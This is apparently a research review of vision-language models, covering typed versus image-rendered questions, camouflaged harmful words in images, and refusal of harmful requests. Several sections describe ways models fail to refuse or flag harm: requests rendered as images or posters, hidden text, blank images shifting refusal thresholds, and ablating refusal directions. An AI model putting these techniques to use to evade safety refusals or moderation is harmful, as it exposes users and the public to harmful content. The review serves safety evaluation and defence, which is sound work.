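- **Two passes:** the model only transcribes the image. The researchers then give it the transcript as a new typed question.

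In the two-pass condition, the model answers from tokens, as it does with any typed question, but the transcript keeps whatever it misread. If misreading causes the gap, the two-pass score should be about as low as the image score. If the model reads well but reasons poorly from images, the score should return to the typed level. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, use the same test and divide the gap into two parts:

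typed − image = (typed − two-pass) + (two-pass − image)

The loss from transcribing is the typed score minus the two-pass score, and the loss from answering straight from the picture is the two-pass score minus the image score. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from typed text, 30.7% from images and 94.8% in two passes. Transcribing therefore caused no loss, since the two-pass score was 1.2 points above the typed score, while answering straight from the picture lowered the score by 64.1 points.

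The full arithmetic results from Sun and colleagues, in percent, are less uniform:

| Model | Typed | Image only | Image, typed instructions | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
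| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did much worse with images alone than with typed text. Two other models did badly even with typed questions, although at least one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can solve such problems. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) told it to reason step by step on a similar set, and it scored 84.4% from text and 82.1% from images. Some models may have skipped the working because Sun and colleagues told them to put only the final answer between two tags. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instructions moved from the image to typed text, so the gap between text and image scores depends heavily on the prompt.

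A model that can read the questions may still score low on the two-pass test. GPT-5.2 scored 68.2% in two passes but 96.5% when it answered directly from the image. A transcript may lose a number or a symbol, and a model may answer a question when asked to copy it. A high two-pass score is therefore more informative than a low one. On general knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.4% from text, 71.0% from images and 73.6% in two passes, so separating transcription from answering recovered only about a third of the loss.

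Lau and colleagues found a clearer pattern on harder mathematics. Four small models averaged 7.2 points lower with images than with text, but their two-pass scores were within about 2 points of their text scores. They also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers followed a correct transcription. A high percentage is expected, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as text. Newer models still show a gap on graduate-level science, where Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images.

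### Short answers to pictured questions

One arithmetic problem concerns a hiker on a 12-mile trail who covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the next. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour? Given the typed problem, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that she had one hour left for 6 miles and answered 6, but given an image of the same problem, it wrote only "12".

This was typical of the model, whose arithmetic answers averaged 617 characters for typed questions and 32 for images. Adding "Please think step-by-step" to the image raised its accuracy from 30.7% to 87.0%, closing about 90% of the gap to its typed score. The same sentence raised InternVL3-8B from 42.5% to 70.6% and Pixtral-12B from 8.1% to 73.2%. This test changes the prompt directly, so it is better evidence than answer length that leaving out the working causes many of the errors, although some other settings also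 differed between the runs.

Answer length does not explain every case. In arithmetic, InternVL3-8B wrote about 142 words per answer from images and 131 from text, yet its accuracy was 35 points lower with images. On general knowledge, it wrote far more for images because it often copied out the question first, and its accuracy was still lower. Lau and colleagues also report that answer length does not account for the gap they found.

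Van Sprang and colleagues measured how often each of 15 models gave the same answer to a question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. They told the models to reason step by step and counted only questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave consistent answers 90.7% of the time, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 14.9% of the time. Inconsistency doesn't always lower accuracy, since a model can get some questions right only as text and others only as images. But on arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 79.4% with text to 50.5% with images. Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, which may explain some of that drop.

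Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 errors. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of the errors on text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign that images suppress step-by-step working without damaging knowledge or logic. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant when they compared the same models on the same tests.

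### Training models to write out their working

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. The model first solves several thousand typed questions, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the correct result. They then train the model to produce each of these solutions from an image of the question. They change only the language part of the model and leave the image encoder as it was.

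After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.7% on pictured arithmetic and 94.1% on typed arithmetic. Its average answer to an image grew from 4 words to 110. Training both the encoder and the language part gave 92.6% without the incorrect solutions and 91.3% with them. This small difference suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its working. Training only the encoder gave 85.3%. With hidden letters, by contrast, training only the language part achieved little because the model had not recognised the letters.

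The results for general knowledge are less impressive. Training on knowledge questions reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU from 7.4 points to 0.5, but mostly because its typed score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its image score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%.

Lau and colleagues trained the same model on images of mathematics problems that it had solved only as text, rewarding correct answers. Its score on images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems as text raised that score to 79.3%, so most of the improvement came from practice at mathematics, and using images added about 3 points.

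Xing and colleagues suggest that models do worse when instructions are shown as images because their training rarely includes such images. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model averaged 37.3% on five language tests given as text and 27.3% when they were given as images. Light training on instructions shown as images raised the image average to 37.8%, but much of that gain came from a large improvement at judging the sentiment of sentences. On MMLU, the trained model scored 52.5% from images, still below the 61.9% it had scored from text before the training.

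Developers may therefore be able to close much of the gap without rebuilding their models. It is unclear whether requests shown as images weaken refusal for the same reason, since a model can refuse in one short sentence.

### Fonts and handwriting

Sun and colleagues also presented the questions in white on black, in a monospaced font, and in a handwriting font. These changes shifted accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and only the handwriting font lowered it on average.

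To check whether models could read the handwriting, Sun and colleagues had two of them transcribe 50 questions from each of three tests. The models got between 0.9% and 6.1% of the words wrong, and these errors did not predict which questions they would answer incorrectly. The researchers conclude that misreading alone does not explain why models did worse on handwritten questions.

Their sample is a poor test of this claim because handwriting did little harm to accuracy in it. In five of the six combinations of model and test, the model scored higher on the 50 handwritten questions than on the full test in the normal font. The exception was school science with InternVL3-8B, which misread only 2.2% of the handwritten words but scored 68.0%, compared with 90.3% on the full test. A sample of 50 is too small for a precise comparison, but this is the only clear example in the check of a model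 that transcribed handwriting well and still answered much worse.

By contrast, van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font, although colour and resolution did matter. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between two plain fonts and a cursive one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy, but this font comparison did measure accuracy. The disagreement more likely comes from the prompts and the choice of questions, since van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and left out any question that a model had misread.

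*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these two. Three standard fonts gave similar accuracy, but a brush script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%. The size of the effect may depend on whether a model writes out its working. If an unusual font mainly makes a model less likely to do so, its effect should shrink when the prompt requires step-by-step reasoning. Researchers could test this by repeating the 38-point comparison with and without that instruction.

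### When images do little or no harm

GPT-5.2 lost no more than 1.4 points on any of the five sets of questions that Sun and colleagues turned into images. But its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 57.8% on Liu and colleagues' 1,500 questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6 points. Many of these questions also came with a separate picture, but GPT-5.2 lost 13 points even on those without one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to difficulty in reading. Very small print lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B also had a smaller gap than InternVL3.5-8B, and it does better on tests of reading text in images. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, InternVL3.5-8B had the smaller gap. Reading skill may well matter for small or unclear print, but two models are too few to show that it explains the gap in general.

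Models sometimes answer questions better from images than from typed text. On questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from typed text and 77.3% from images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because models have seen many such pages in training. That can explain only a small part of the improvement, since GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% from plain images of the papers' text. For Wikipedia passages, the original layout did not help Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 95.0% from text, 95.5% from plain images and 84.5% from screenshots. The screenshots sometimes differed from the passages the questions were based on, so the layout may not have caused the drop.

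In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap on a different task. They replaced words in typed questions with pictures of the things the words name, such as a gas tank. All 42 models did worse, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points. When they used images of the same written words instead, seven of nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the gap for these seven therefore came from recognising objects rather than reading. Models trained to reason had smaller gaps, but asking other models to reason step by step did not reliably help. This fits the arithmetic results if written reasoning helps mainly once the model has identified what the picture contains.

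### The cost of effortful reading for people

People take longer to read text that is hard to see, and the effort may leave them less capacity to understand it. Gao, Stine-Morrow and colleagues tested this idea in *Visual Noise Disrupts Conceptual Integration in Reading* (2011). Students read passages word by word through different amounts of visual noise. With more noise, they put more effort into identifying words and less into connecting ideas, and they recalled fewer of the most important points.

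In Rayner and colleagues' study, however, people who read sentences with swapped letters still did fairly well on comprehension questions. The results are compatible if simple questions miss losses that a recall test detects, or if readers find it harder to compensate for noise than for swapped letters.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly but had no effect on how many trick mathematics problems they solved correctly. The paper combined a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues with 16 attempts to repeat it. Alter's team had reported that students solved more problems when the font was hard to read, which suggested that such fonts might make people think more carefully.

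Qwen3-VL-8B's shortened answers are probably a different kind of effect. The questions in its images were clearly printed, and its two-pass score shows that it could read them. People spend more time on difficult text, whereas the model wrote less about text it could read easily. Adding a single sentence also restored most of its accuracy, which would be surprising if reading the image had used up a limited capacity. It is more likely that the model learned in training to answer questions about images briefly.

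Models could still have a capacity limit that these experiments did not reveal. To test for one, researchers could make the print gradually harder to read, require written working for every problem, and keep only the problems the model transcribes perfectly. If difficult reading leaves less capacity for reasoning, accuracy should fall faster on problems with many steps than on problems with one. If the gap comes only from habit, print quality should make little difference once the model has to show its working. People could solve the same problems under a time limit, so they could not make up for difficult print by reading more slowly.

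## Harmful words camouflaged in pictures

A model that doesn't object to a picture containing a harmful word may have failed to read the word, or may have read it and misjudged it. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called CamHarmTI that scores reading and judging separately. On one kind of camouflage, most models lost points mainly because they did not read the words. On the harder kinds, the models read so few words that the test provides little evidence about their judgement.

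### Posts with a missing word

CamHarmTI contains over 4,500 invented social media posts, with more than 1,500 for each of three kinds of camouflage. Each post has a harmless caption and a picture. The picture shows a sentence with one word missing. The missing word, which makes the sentence harmful, is camouflaged elsewhere in the picture. In the first kind, recognisable objects form the letters. In the second, the arrangement of a whole scene forms them. In the third, the letters differ from their surroundings only in brightness. As a control, Li and colleagues printed the same wording in black on white.

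Peng and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models still read hidden text poorly. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, to act as content moderators. The models had to transcribe the text in the picture and decide whether the post broke rules on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm.

In the main test, each model saw only the posts it had judged correctly as typed text in a preliminary round, where it had to call the complete sentence harmful and the incomplete one harmless. This makes the main test easier, because the models have already shown they can judge the wording.

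CamHarmTI tests moderation, so it cannot show how often camouflage keeps a chatbot from refusing a harmful request. A moderator is told to look for harm in someone else's post and only has to report it, while a chatbot has to notice the harm in a request without being told to look, and then decline.

### Readers who know to search

On words formed by the arrangement of a scene, GPT-4o read 0.3% and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, read 2.10%. Li and colleagues' summary wrongly attributes the 2.10% to GPT-4o when contrasting it with human accuracy of over 95.75%.

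The human figure comes from four readers who knew that the pictures contained hidden words and inspected 300 posts each. Another 114 people, who did not know this, judged whether six posts were harmful. These are the results for both groups, in percent:

| Camouflage | Words read, informed readers | Judged harmful, uninformed phone users | Judged harmful, uninformed desktop users |
|---|---|---|---|
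| Objects | 97.00 | 70.45 | 67.86 |
| Arrangement of a scene | 95.75 | 71.43 | 64.39 |
| Brightness | 98.25 | 89.29 | 68.18 |

Each reading score covers 400 attempts, but each judgement score covers only two posts, so one unusually easy post could have raised it a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that phone users did better because of pixel density and screen size. A smaller picture may help the way stepping back does, but only 17 people used desktops. If those 17 and the 97 phone users each judged two posts, the percentages don't match whole numbers of answers, so some answers may be missing.

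People can notice much more when they know to search. Those busy with a demanding task can miss large, visible objects, which psychologists call inattentional blindness (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the example of a gorilla walking among basketball players). *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. The uninformed people in CamHarmTI had an easier task because they were looking for harm, and the gap in the sentence gave them a reason to search the picture. Someone scrolling quickly through social media would probably notice less.

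Knowing to search may matter more than knowing exactly what to look for. *On the Hunt* (Hess, Wismer and colleagues, 2016) asked people to find a distorted patch in pictures of forests. Seeing the patch beforehand made little difference to how well they did, but people generally improved with practice. The four readers in CamHarmTI may also have improved as they worked through their 300 posts.

The choice of pictures also favoured people. Li and colleagues checked by hand that the hidden words were legible, and they rated pictures partly on how poorly text-recognition software detected the words at full size.

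In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people can miss hidden words even when they know the possible messages. Three annotators who had the list of 62 messages looked for hateful words and symbols in computer-generated scenes. They eventually found a word in 604 pictures, but in 356 of these (59%) they saw it only in blurred or shrunken copies. Symbols were easier, and the annotators spotted 783 of 967 right away. The readers in CamHarmTI could inspect each picture carefully, which may explain part of their higher scores.

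Warnings helped models very little. Qu and colleagues gave nine models increasingly explicit hints that the pictures might contain hidden patterns, and then a prompt with step-by-step instructions for finding them. No model flagged more than 10.2% of the hidden words or symbols as hateful. GPT-4o had flagged all of the same messages when they were in plain view. Blurring the pictures and strengthening their contrast helped more than the warnings did, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%.

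### Separating reading from judging

A model's rate of correct judgement depends on how many words it reads and on how it judges posts in each case. The share of posts it judges harmful is

share judged harmful = r · q₁ + (1 − r) · q₀

Here r is the share of hidden words that the model reads, q₁ is the rate of correct judgement when it reads the word, and q₀ is the rate when it does not.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B read all the plain text and judged 97.5% of those posts harmful, so its q₁ was 97.5/100, or 97.5%. When objects formed the words, it read 73.7% of them. It both read the word and judged the post harmful in 72.6% of cases, so its q₁ was 72.6/73.7, or 98.5%. It also judged 20.4% of the posts with unread words harmful. Putting these figures into the equation gives

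0.737 × 98.5% + 0.263 × 20.4% = 78.0%

The share of posts the model classified as harmful fell from 97.5% to 78.0%, almost entirely because it did not read some of the words. Its classification of the words it did read did not get worse.

The supplement to the 2026 version of *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* lists the results needed to repeat this calculation for other models. The last three columns are for words formed from objects, and all figures are percentages:

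| Model | q₁, plain text | r | q₁ | q₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.5 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95.9 | 87.0 | 94.5 | 18.6 |
| Grok 4 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 22.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.1 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 84.4 | 78.5 | 12.9 |

Grok 4 and LLaVA-1.5-13B were somewhat less accurate at judging the words they had read when objects formed those words, so camouflage may affect judging as well as reading. Gemini's judgement seems to have improved, but q₁ only covers posts in which the model read the word. If the words that are easiest to read are in the posts that are easiest to judge, q₁ can rise without any change in how the model judges a given post.

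GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than a quarter of the posts even when they read the wording in plain print, though they had judged the same wording harmful in the typed round. The picture format may have affected their judgement, but the instructions also differed. In the main test, the models were told to treat incomplete phrases as neutral and never to guess a missing word.

### When a model reads almost nothing

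For words formed by the arrangement of a scene, Qwen2.5-VL-72B read the word in only 2 of 354 posts (0.6%). It judged both harmful, so q₁ is 100%, but two posts are far too few to measure a rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. The model judged 11.3% of all the posts in this condition harmful, and in nearly all of these it had not read the word.

LLaVA-1.5-13B labeled 39% of the posts in this condition harmful, although it read only one of the 285 hidden words. Every post in CamHarmTI is harmful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. LLaVA's higher score therefore doesn't show that it read more of the hidden words.

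The uninformed people's scores are uncertain for the same reason. They reported whether a post was harmful but not which word they saw, and some may have guessed the word from the rest of the sentence. Suppose people judged a post harmful every time they read the word and 30% of the time when they could not read it. A score of 70% would then mean they had read 57% of the words. In a fair comparison, both people and models would report the word as well as judge the post, and some posts would have a harmless hidden word.

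*Now You See the Hate* tests a system on harmless pictures as well as hateful ones, using the images from Qu and colleagues, including some with hidden digits. One component is trained to identify the hidden message and another to judge whether it is harmful. The system's accuracy averaged 93.2% across hateful and harmless pictures. It correctly accepted 90.6% of the harmless ones, so it must have flagged about 96% of the hateful ones. Simple image filters without this training averaged at most about 60%, where chance is 50%. Making hidden shapes more visible is therefore not enough if a system cannot tell harmful shapes from harmless ones.

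Li and colleagues also argue that camouflage by brightness separates reading from judging, reporting that the two disagreed in 25.0% of these posts, compared with 18% to 20% for the other kinds. However, their four categories for brightness add up to more than 100%, because the figure for words a model read but judged harmless repeats the figure for all the words it read. With this corrected, the average disagreement across the 12 models is about 19%, close to the 17% and 18% for the other two kinds.

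### Training the image encoder

Li and colleagues trained two small models on 500 posts of each kind, changing only the image encoder. These are the shares of hidden words the models read before and after training, in percent:

| Camouflage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 70.4, 97.8 | 54.1, 82.4 |
| Arrangement of a scene | 0.5, 89.3 | 2.1, 68.1 |
| Brightness | 4.9, 76.4 | 4.6, 58.2 |

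The average gain was about 56 percentage points (63 for Qwen and 49 for LLaVA). Both models' results on a general test of image understanding changed little.

After training, Qwen read 89.3% of the words in the hardest condition, enough for a useful estimate of q₁, and judged 87.6% of the posts harmful. Even if it had flagged every post whose word it did not read, it must have judged at least 86% of the others correctly. Training had not changed its language part, which suggests that the original model could also have judged most of these posts correctly if it had been able to read the words. But the training posts were all harmful, so the encoder may also have learned to signal harm in general.

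LLaVA still misjudged many posts after training. When objects formed the words, it read 82.4% of them but judged only 65.9% of the posts harmful, so its q₁ was at most 80%.

To find where training had its effect, Li and colleagues trained the early, middle or late layers of Qwen's encoder separately. For the two harder kinds of camouflage, training the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training the middle or late layers. For words formed from objects, the choice of layers made little difference. Maps of the encoder's activity also showed early layers responding to wider areas of the picture after training. The separate training runs are stronger evidence than the maps because they change one part of the encoder at a time. Li and colleagues did not train the language part alone, but Peng and colleagues, working with other hidden text, found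 that this helped far less than training the encoder.

People can also learn to find camouflaged objects. *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* describes experiments in which several hundred trials with feedback taught untrained people to tell whether a scene contained a hidden object. They never saw the object on its own, so they could learn only what the backgrounds normally looked like. Researchers could test whether models learn the same way by training them on one set of backgrounds and testing them with the same hidden words on another set.

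Examples in the prompt did not help the way training did. With three examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.57% of the words formed by the arrangement of a scene, compared with 0.56% without any. All the scores for the other two models in this test are identical to two decimal places with and without examples, which suggests an error in the experiment or the table.

Shrinking the pictures made it easier for three models to read both of the harder kinds of camouflage, while adding noise helped only with words formed by the arrangement of a scene. Noise also helped people to recognise the block portraits of 1983, so models, like people, may miss a large shape because they group the parts of a picture wrongly. However, Li and colleagues did not limit their noise to fine detail, so their test does not exactly repeat the human experiment.

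### Legible text that models misjudge

Once a model reads the hidden word in CamHarmTI, the complete sentence is harmful by itself. Harm is harder to judge when the text and the picture are each harmless alone but harmful together. Saha, Suresh and colleagues tested models on such combinations, with the text in clear print, in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026).

Six open models described both the picture and the text adequately in at least 87.5% of their answers, but correctly explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and prompt. Another language model graded these explanations, so the exact figures depend partly on its grading. The models failed mainly at judging harm, unlike in CamHarmTI, where the main difficulty was reading the text.

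Instructions helped more with this problem than with hidden words. When Saha and colleagues told the open models to describe the picture and the text separately before considering them together, the models' average score for telling harmful from harmless posts rose by 17.5 points. The researchers also changed the text on 457 harmful pictures to make the posts harmless. The models judged both the original and the changed version correctly in at most 35% of cases.

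## Refusal of harmful text, typed and rendered

Camouflage can keep a model from reading harmful words, but models can usually read a request in clear print. Recent open models refuse most harmful requests shown as images of clearly printed text, though they often refuse typed requests at a higher rate. They are much less consistent about harmful pictures without words. Adding an image, even a blank one, can also make a model more or less likely to refuse a typed request.

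### Ten models, three questions and eight image conditions

The fullest comparison comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They gave 472 harmful requests to ten open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The typed part of each prompt took one of three forms:

- the harmful request itself
- an unrelated harmless question
- a neutral instruction, which said that the image showed an activity and asked for the steps to perform it.

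The researchers combined each form with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture related to the request, and the request itself rendered in plain print, in handwriting or as a poster. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows some of the refusal rates, in percent, with rendered requests in plain print:

| Model | Typed request, no image | Neutral instruction, rendered request | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Harmless question, rendered request | Harmless question, harmful picture |
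|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 42.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 54.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
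| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 3.5 |

On average, the models refused 93% of the typed requests. Under the neutral instruction, they refused 88% of the rendered requests and 65% of the harmful pictures. With a harmless question, the averages fell to 29% for rendered requests and 18% for harmful pictures.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the text a model recovers from an image, not on the harm the image depicts. On this view, a rendered request that the model can read affects refusal about as much as a typed one, and a picture of the same harm affects it less because it contains no words.

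### Other explanations for the pattern

Refusal rates for typed requests are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of ten models refused when typed. This selection alone guarantees an average of 80% or more. The results therefore apply to requests that most models refuse as harmful, and may not hold for borderline ones.

The typed and neutral conditions also set different tasks. A typed request asks for something specific, while the neutral instruction asks for the steps of an activity in a scene. A page of print shows no scene, so a model might reply that it sees no activity to describe. Under the judge's instructions, a generic non-answer counted as a refusal, so some of the recorded refusals of rendered requests may be such replies. Rendering harmless sentences under the same instruction would show how many, but none of the eight image conditions included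 this test. The researchers also did not measure transcription accuracy, so their results, unlike those of CamHarmTI, can't separate a model's ability to read the text from its judgment of whether the text is harmful.

Models may also refuse harmful pictures less often than rendered requests because the harm in pictures is less explicit, even if the models are equally sensitive to harm in both forms. A picture usually contains less information about what someone wants than a written request does. For example, a photograph of a knife could illustrate a recipe or a threat, and a sentence about the knife would normally make clear which. The results for two versions of Qwen3.5-9B fit this explanation. The ordinary version refused 93.4% of the harmful pictures, while the version that reasons before answering refused only 50.8%, perhaps because its reasoning produced harmless interpretations.

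With an ordinary photograph attached, the models refused an average of 14% of harmless questions, perhaps because the photograph had nothing to do with the question. Attaching a harmful picture instead raised the refusal rate by only 4 percentage points, while attaching a harmful request rendered as an image raised it by 15. We would expect text to have the larger effect if models automatically read words they have not been asked about.

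Both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, however, refused harmless questions about as often when the image showed a harmful request as when it showed an ordinary photograph. Under the neutral instruction, they refused at least 93% of the same rendered requests, so they could probably read the text. All ten models refused harmless questions less often when the harmful request appeared as a poster than in plain print. For Gemma-4-31B, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.6%. The poster lettering may have been harder to read, or the models may have treated it as part of an ordinary picture.

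In nine of the ten models, the refusal rate was slightly lower when the image repeated the typed harmful request than when the image was blank. This counts against the simplest version of the conclusion. If refusal depended on how much harmful text a model received, repeating the request should have made refusal at least as likely.

### Rendered text in other models

*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) found that four older open models understood fewer harmful requests when some of the words were in an image, and also refused fewer. The researchers counted a request as understood if the model either refused it or gave a relevant answer, so fewer refusals alone could lower the understanding score. However, understanding also fell on a control set of harmless questions, where refusals should have almost no effect on the score, so the models did have trouble with the images.

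Downer and colleagues report that refusals also fell among requests the models understood, which suggests that misreading was not the only cause. But a model that missed the most harmful words could still give an answer that the automatic judge considered relevant. The models, versions of LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5, read text in images poorly, and the researchers expected leading commercial models to do better.

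In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found the opposite difference in two commercial models, which complied less often with harmful text in images than with the same text typed. Two other models complied at more similar rates in the two formats.

Mismatched generalization is the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered. These results limit how much it can explain. Rendered text may once have fallen into this gap for many models, but the high refusal rates in the ten-model comparison suggest that safety training now either includes rendered text or carries over to it, at least for plainly harmful requests.

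### What a blank image does to refusal

Rendering a typed request changes the form of the words and also gives the model an image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the image alone by attaching a plain white one to typed requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a harmless prank.

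An image could make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could make the model more or less willing to refuse anything. The researchers separated these effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for a similar problem in perception. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

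threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with a lower threshold refuses more of both kinds of request.

With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 40.0% to 74.1% of the harmless requests and from 90.1% to 96.8% of the harmful ones. Its threshold fell by 0.73 and its separation by 0.34, from 1.53 to 1.19. The model mainly became more likely to refuse either kind of request, though it also became somewhat worse at telling them apart.

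The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings. Models refused more in ten of these and less in seven. In 14 settings, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, always in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models become stricter and others looser.

The image's content made little difference. The effects of the blank image and of a photograph correlated at 0.97 across the settings. Added length does not explain most of the results either. The researchers compared the image with filler text of the same token length, and in 11 of the 15 settings with a clear effect, the filler had a much smaller effect or the opposite one. In the other four, the filler's effect was about as large as the image's or larger, so length may be the cause there.

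These models process input from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't change how the model processes the request's words. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the image must act later, as the model prepares its answer. In one model, the researchers measured the average change that the image made to the activations just before the answer. They then added this change to the activations for 100 harmless typed requests without an image, which raised refusals from 44 to 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

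Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the typed question and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that this is wrong. The image does matter in their results, but what a request asks for matters more, which supports the word "primarily". Separation and changes in threshold are on the same scale, and in every setting the separation between harmful and harmless requests without an image was larger than the change in threshold caused by the blank image. The closest case was 1.11 against 0.85.

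The choice of requests also helps to explain the disagreement. When almost every model already refuses a request, refusals can't increase much, and the request may be so plainly harmful that a small change in the threshold for refusing doesn't matter. Even so, in the ten-model comparison, adding a blank image to typed requests raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals by 10 points and lowered GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's by 7. To measure the effect of rendering alone, researchers should compare a rendered request with a typed request plus a blank image.

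### Where refusal happens inside a model

Li and colleagues also searched the language part of each model for units that influence refusal. A unit here is one of roughly a million numbers the model computes as it processes its input. They found 48 to 130 units per model that affected refusal of typed requests, but at most nine that affected refusal of harmful pictures.

Disabling the text units lowered refusal of typed requests by an average of 43 percentage points and hardly changed the models' scores on knowledge tests. It also lowered refusal of harmful pictures under the neutral instruction by 20 points, so the models must use some of the same units to refuse both. Disabling the picture units had no consistent effect under that instruction, lowering refusal by 7 points in one model and raising it by 24 in another.

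These units may not detect harm. In the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, disabling the text units mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and changed far fewer decisions to refuse. A single collection supplied 83% of the harmful images used to find the picture units. Those units affected refusal of other images from that collection by a median of 17 points but had little effect elsewhere. A more varied set of images might have revealed units that respond to visual harm in general.

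The researchers then looked for directions, or patterns of activity across many units. Removing five directions reduced refusal of typed requests almost as much as removing many more, but for harmful pictures the effect kept growing up to about fifty. They conclude that refusal of text is concentrated in about five directions, whereas visual safety needs at least fifty.

The evidence for this contrast is mixed. The best support for the claim about text comes from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing five directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five text directions accounted for only 5 points, so they can't explain most of that model's refusals of typed requests.

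Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also the only model for which the researchers report the effect of removing random directions. For pictures, removing one direction lowered refusal by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing fifty lowered it by 28 points more than removing fifty random ones. In this model, a single direction therefore had most of the effect that random damage cannot explain. In three other models, the effect on pictures grew by 9 to 35 points when fifty directions were removed instead of five, but without the random comparison it is unclear how much of that growth was specific to safety.

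### Whether refusal learned from text transfers to pictures

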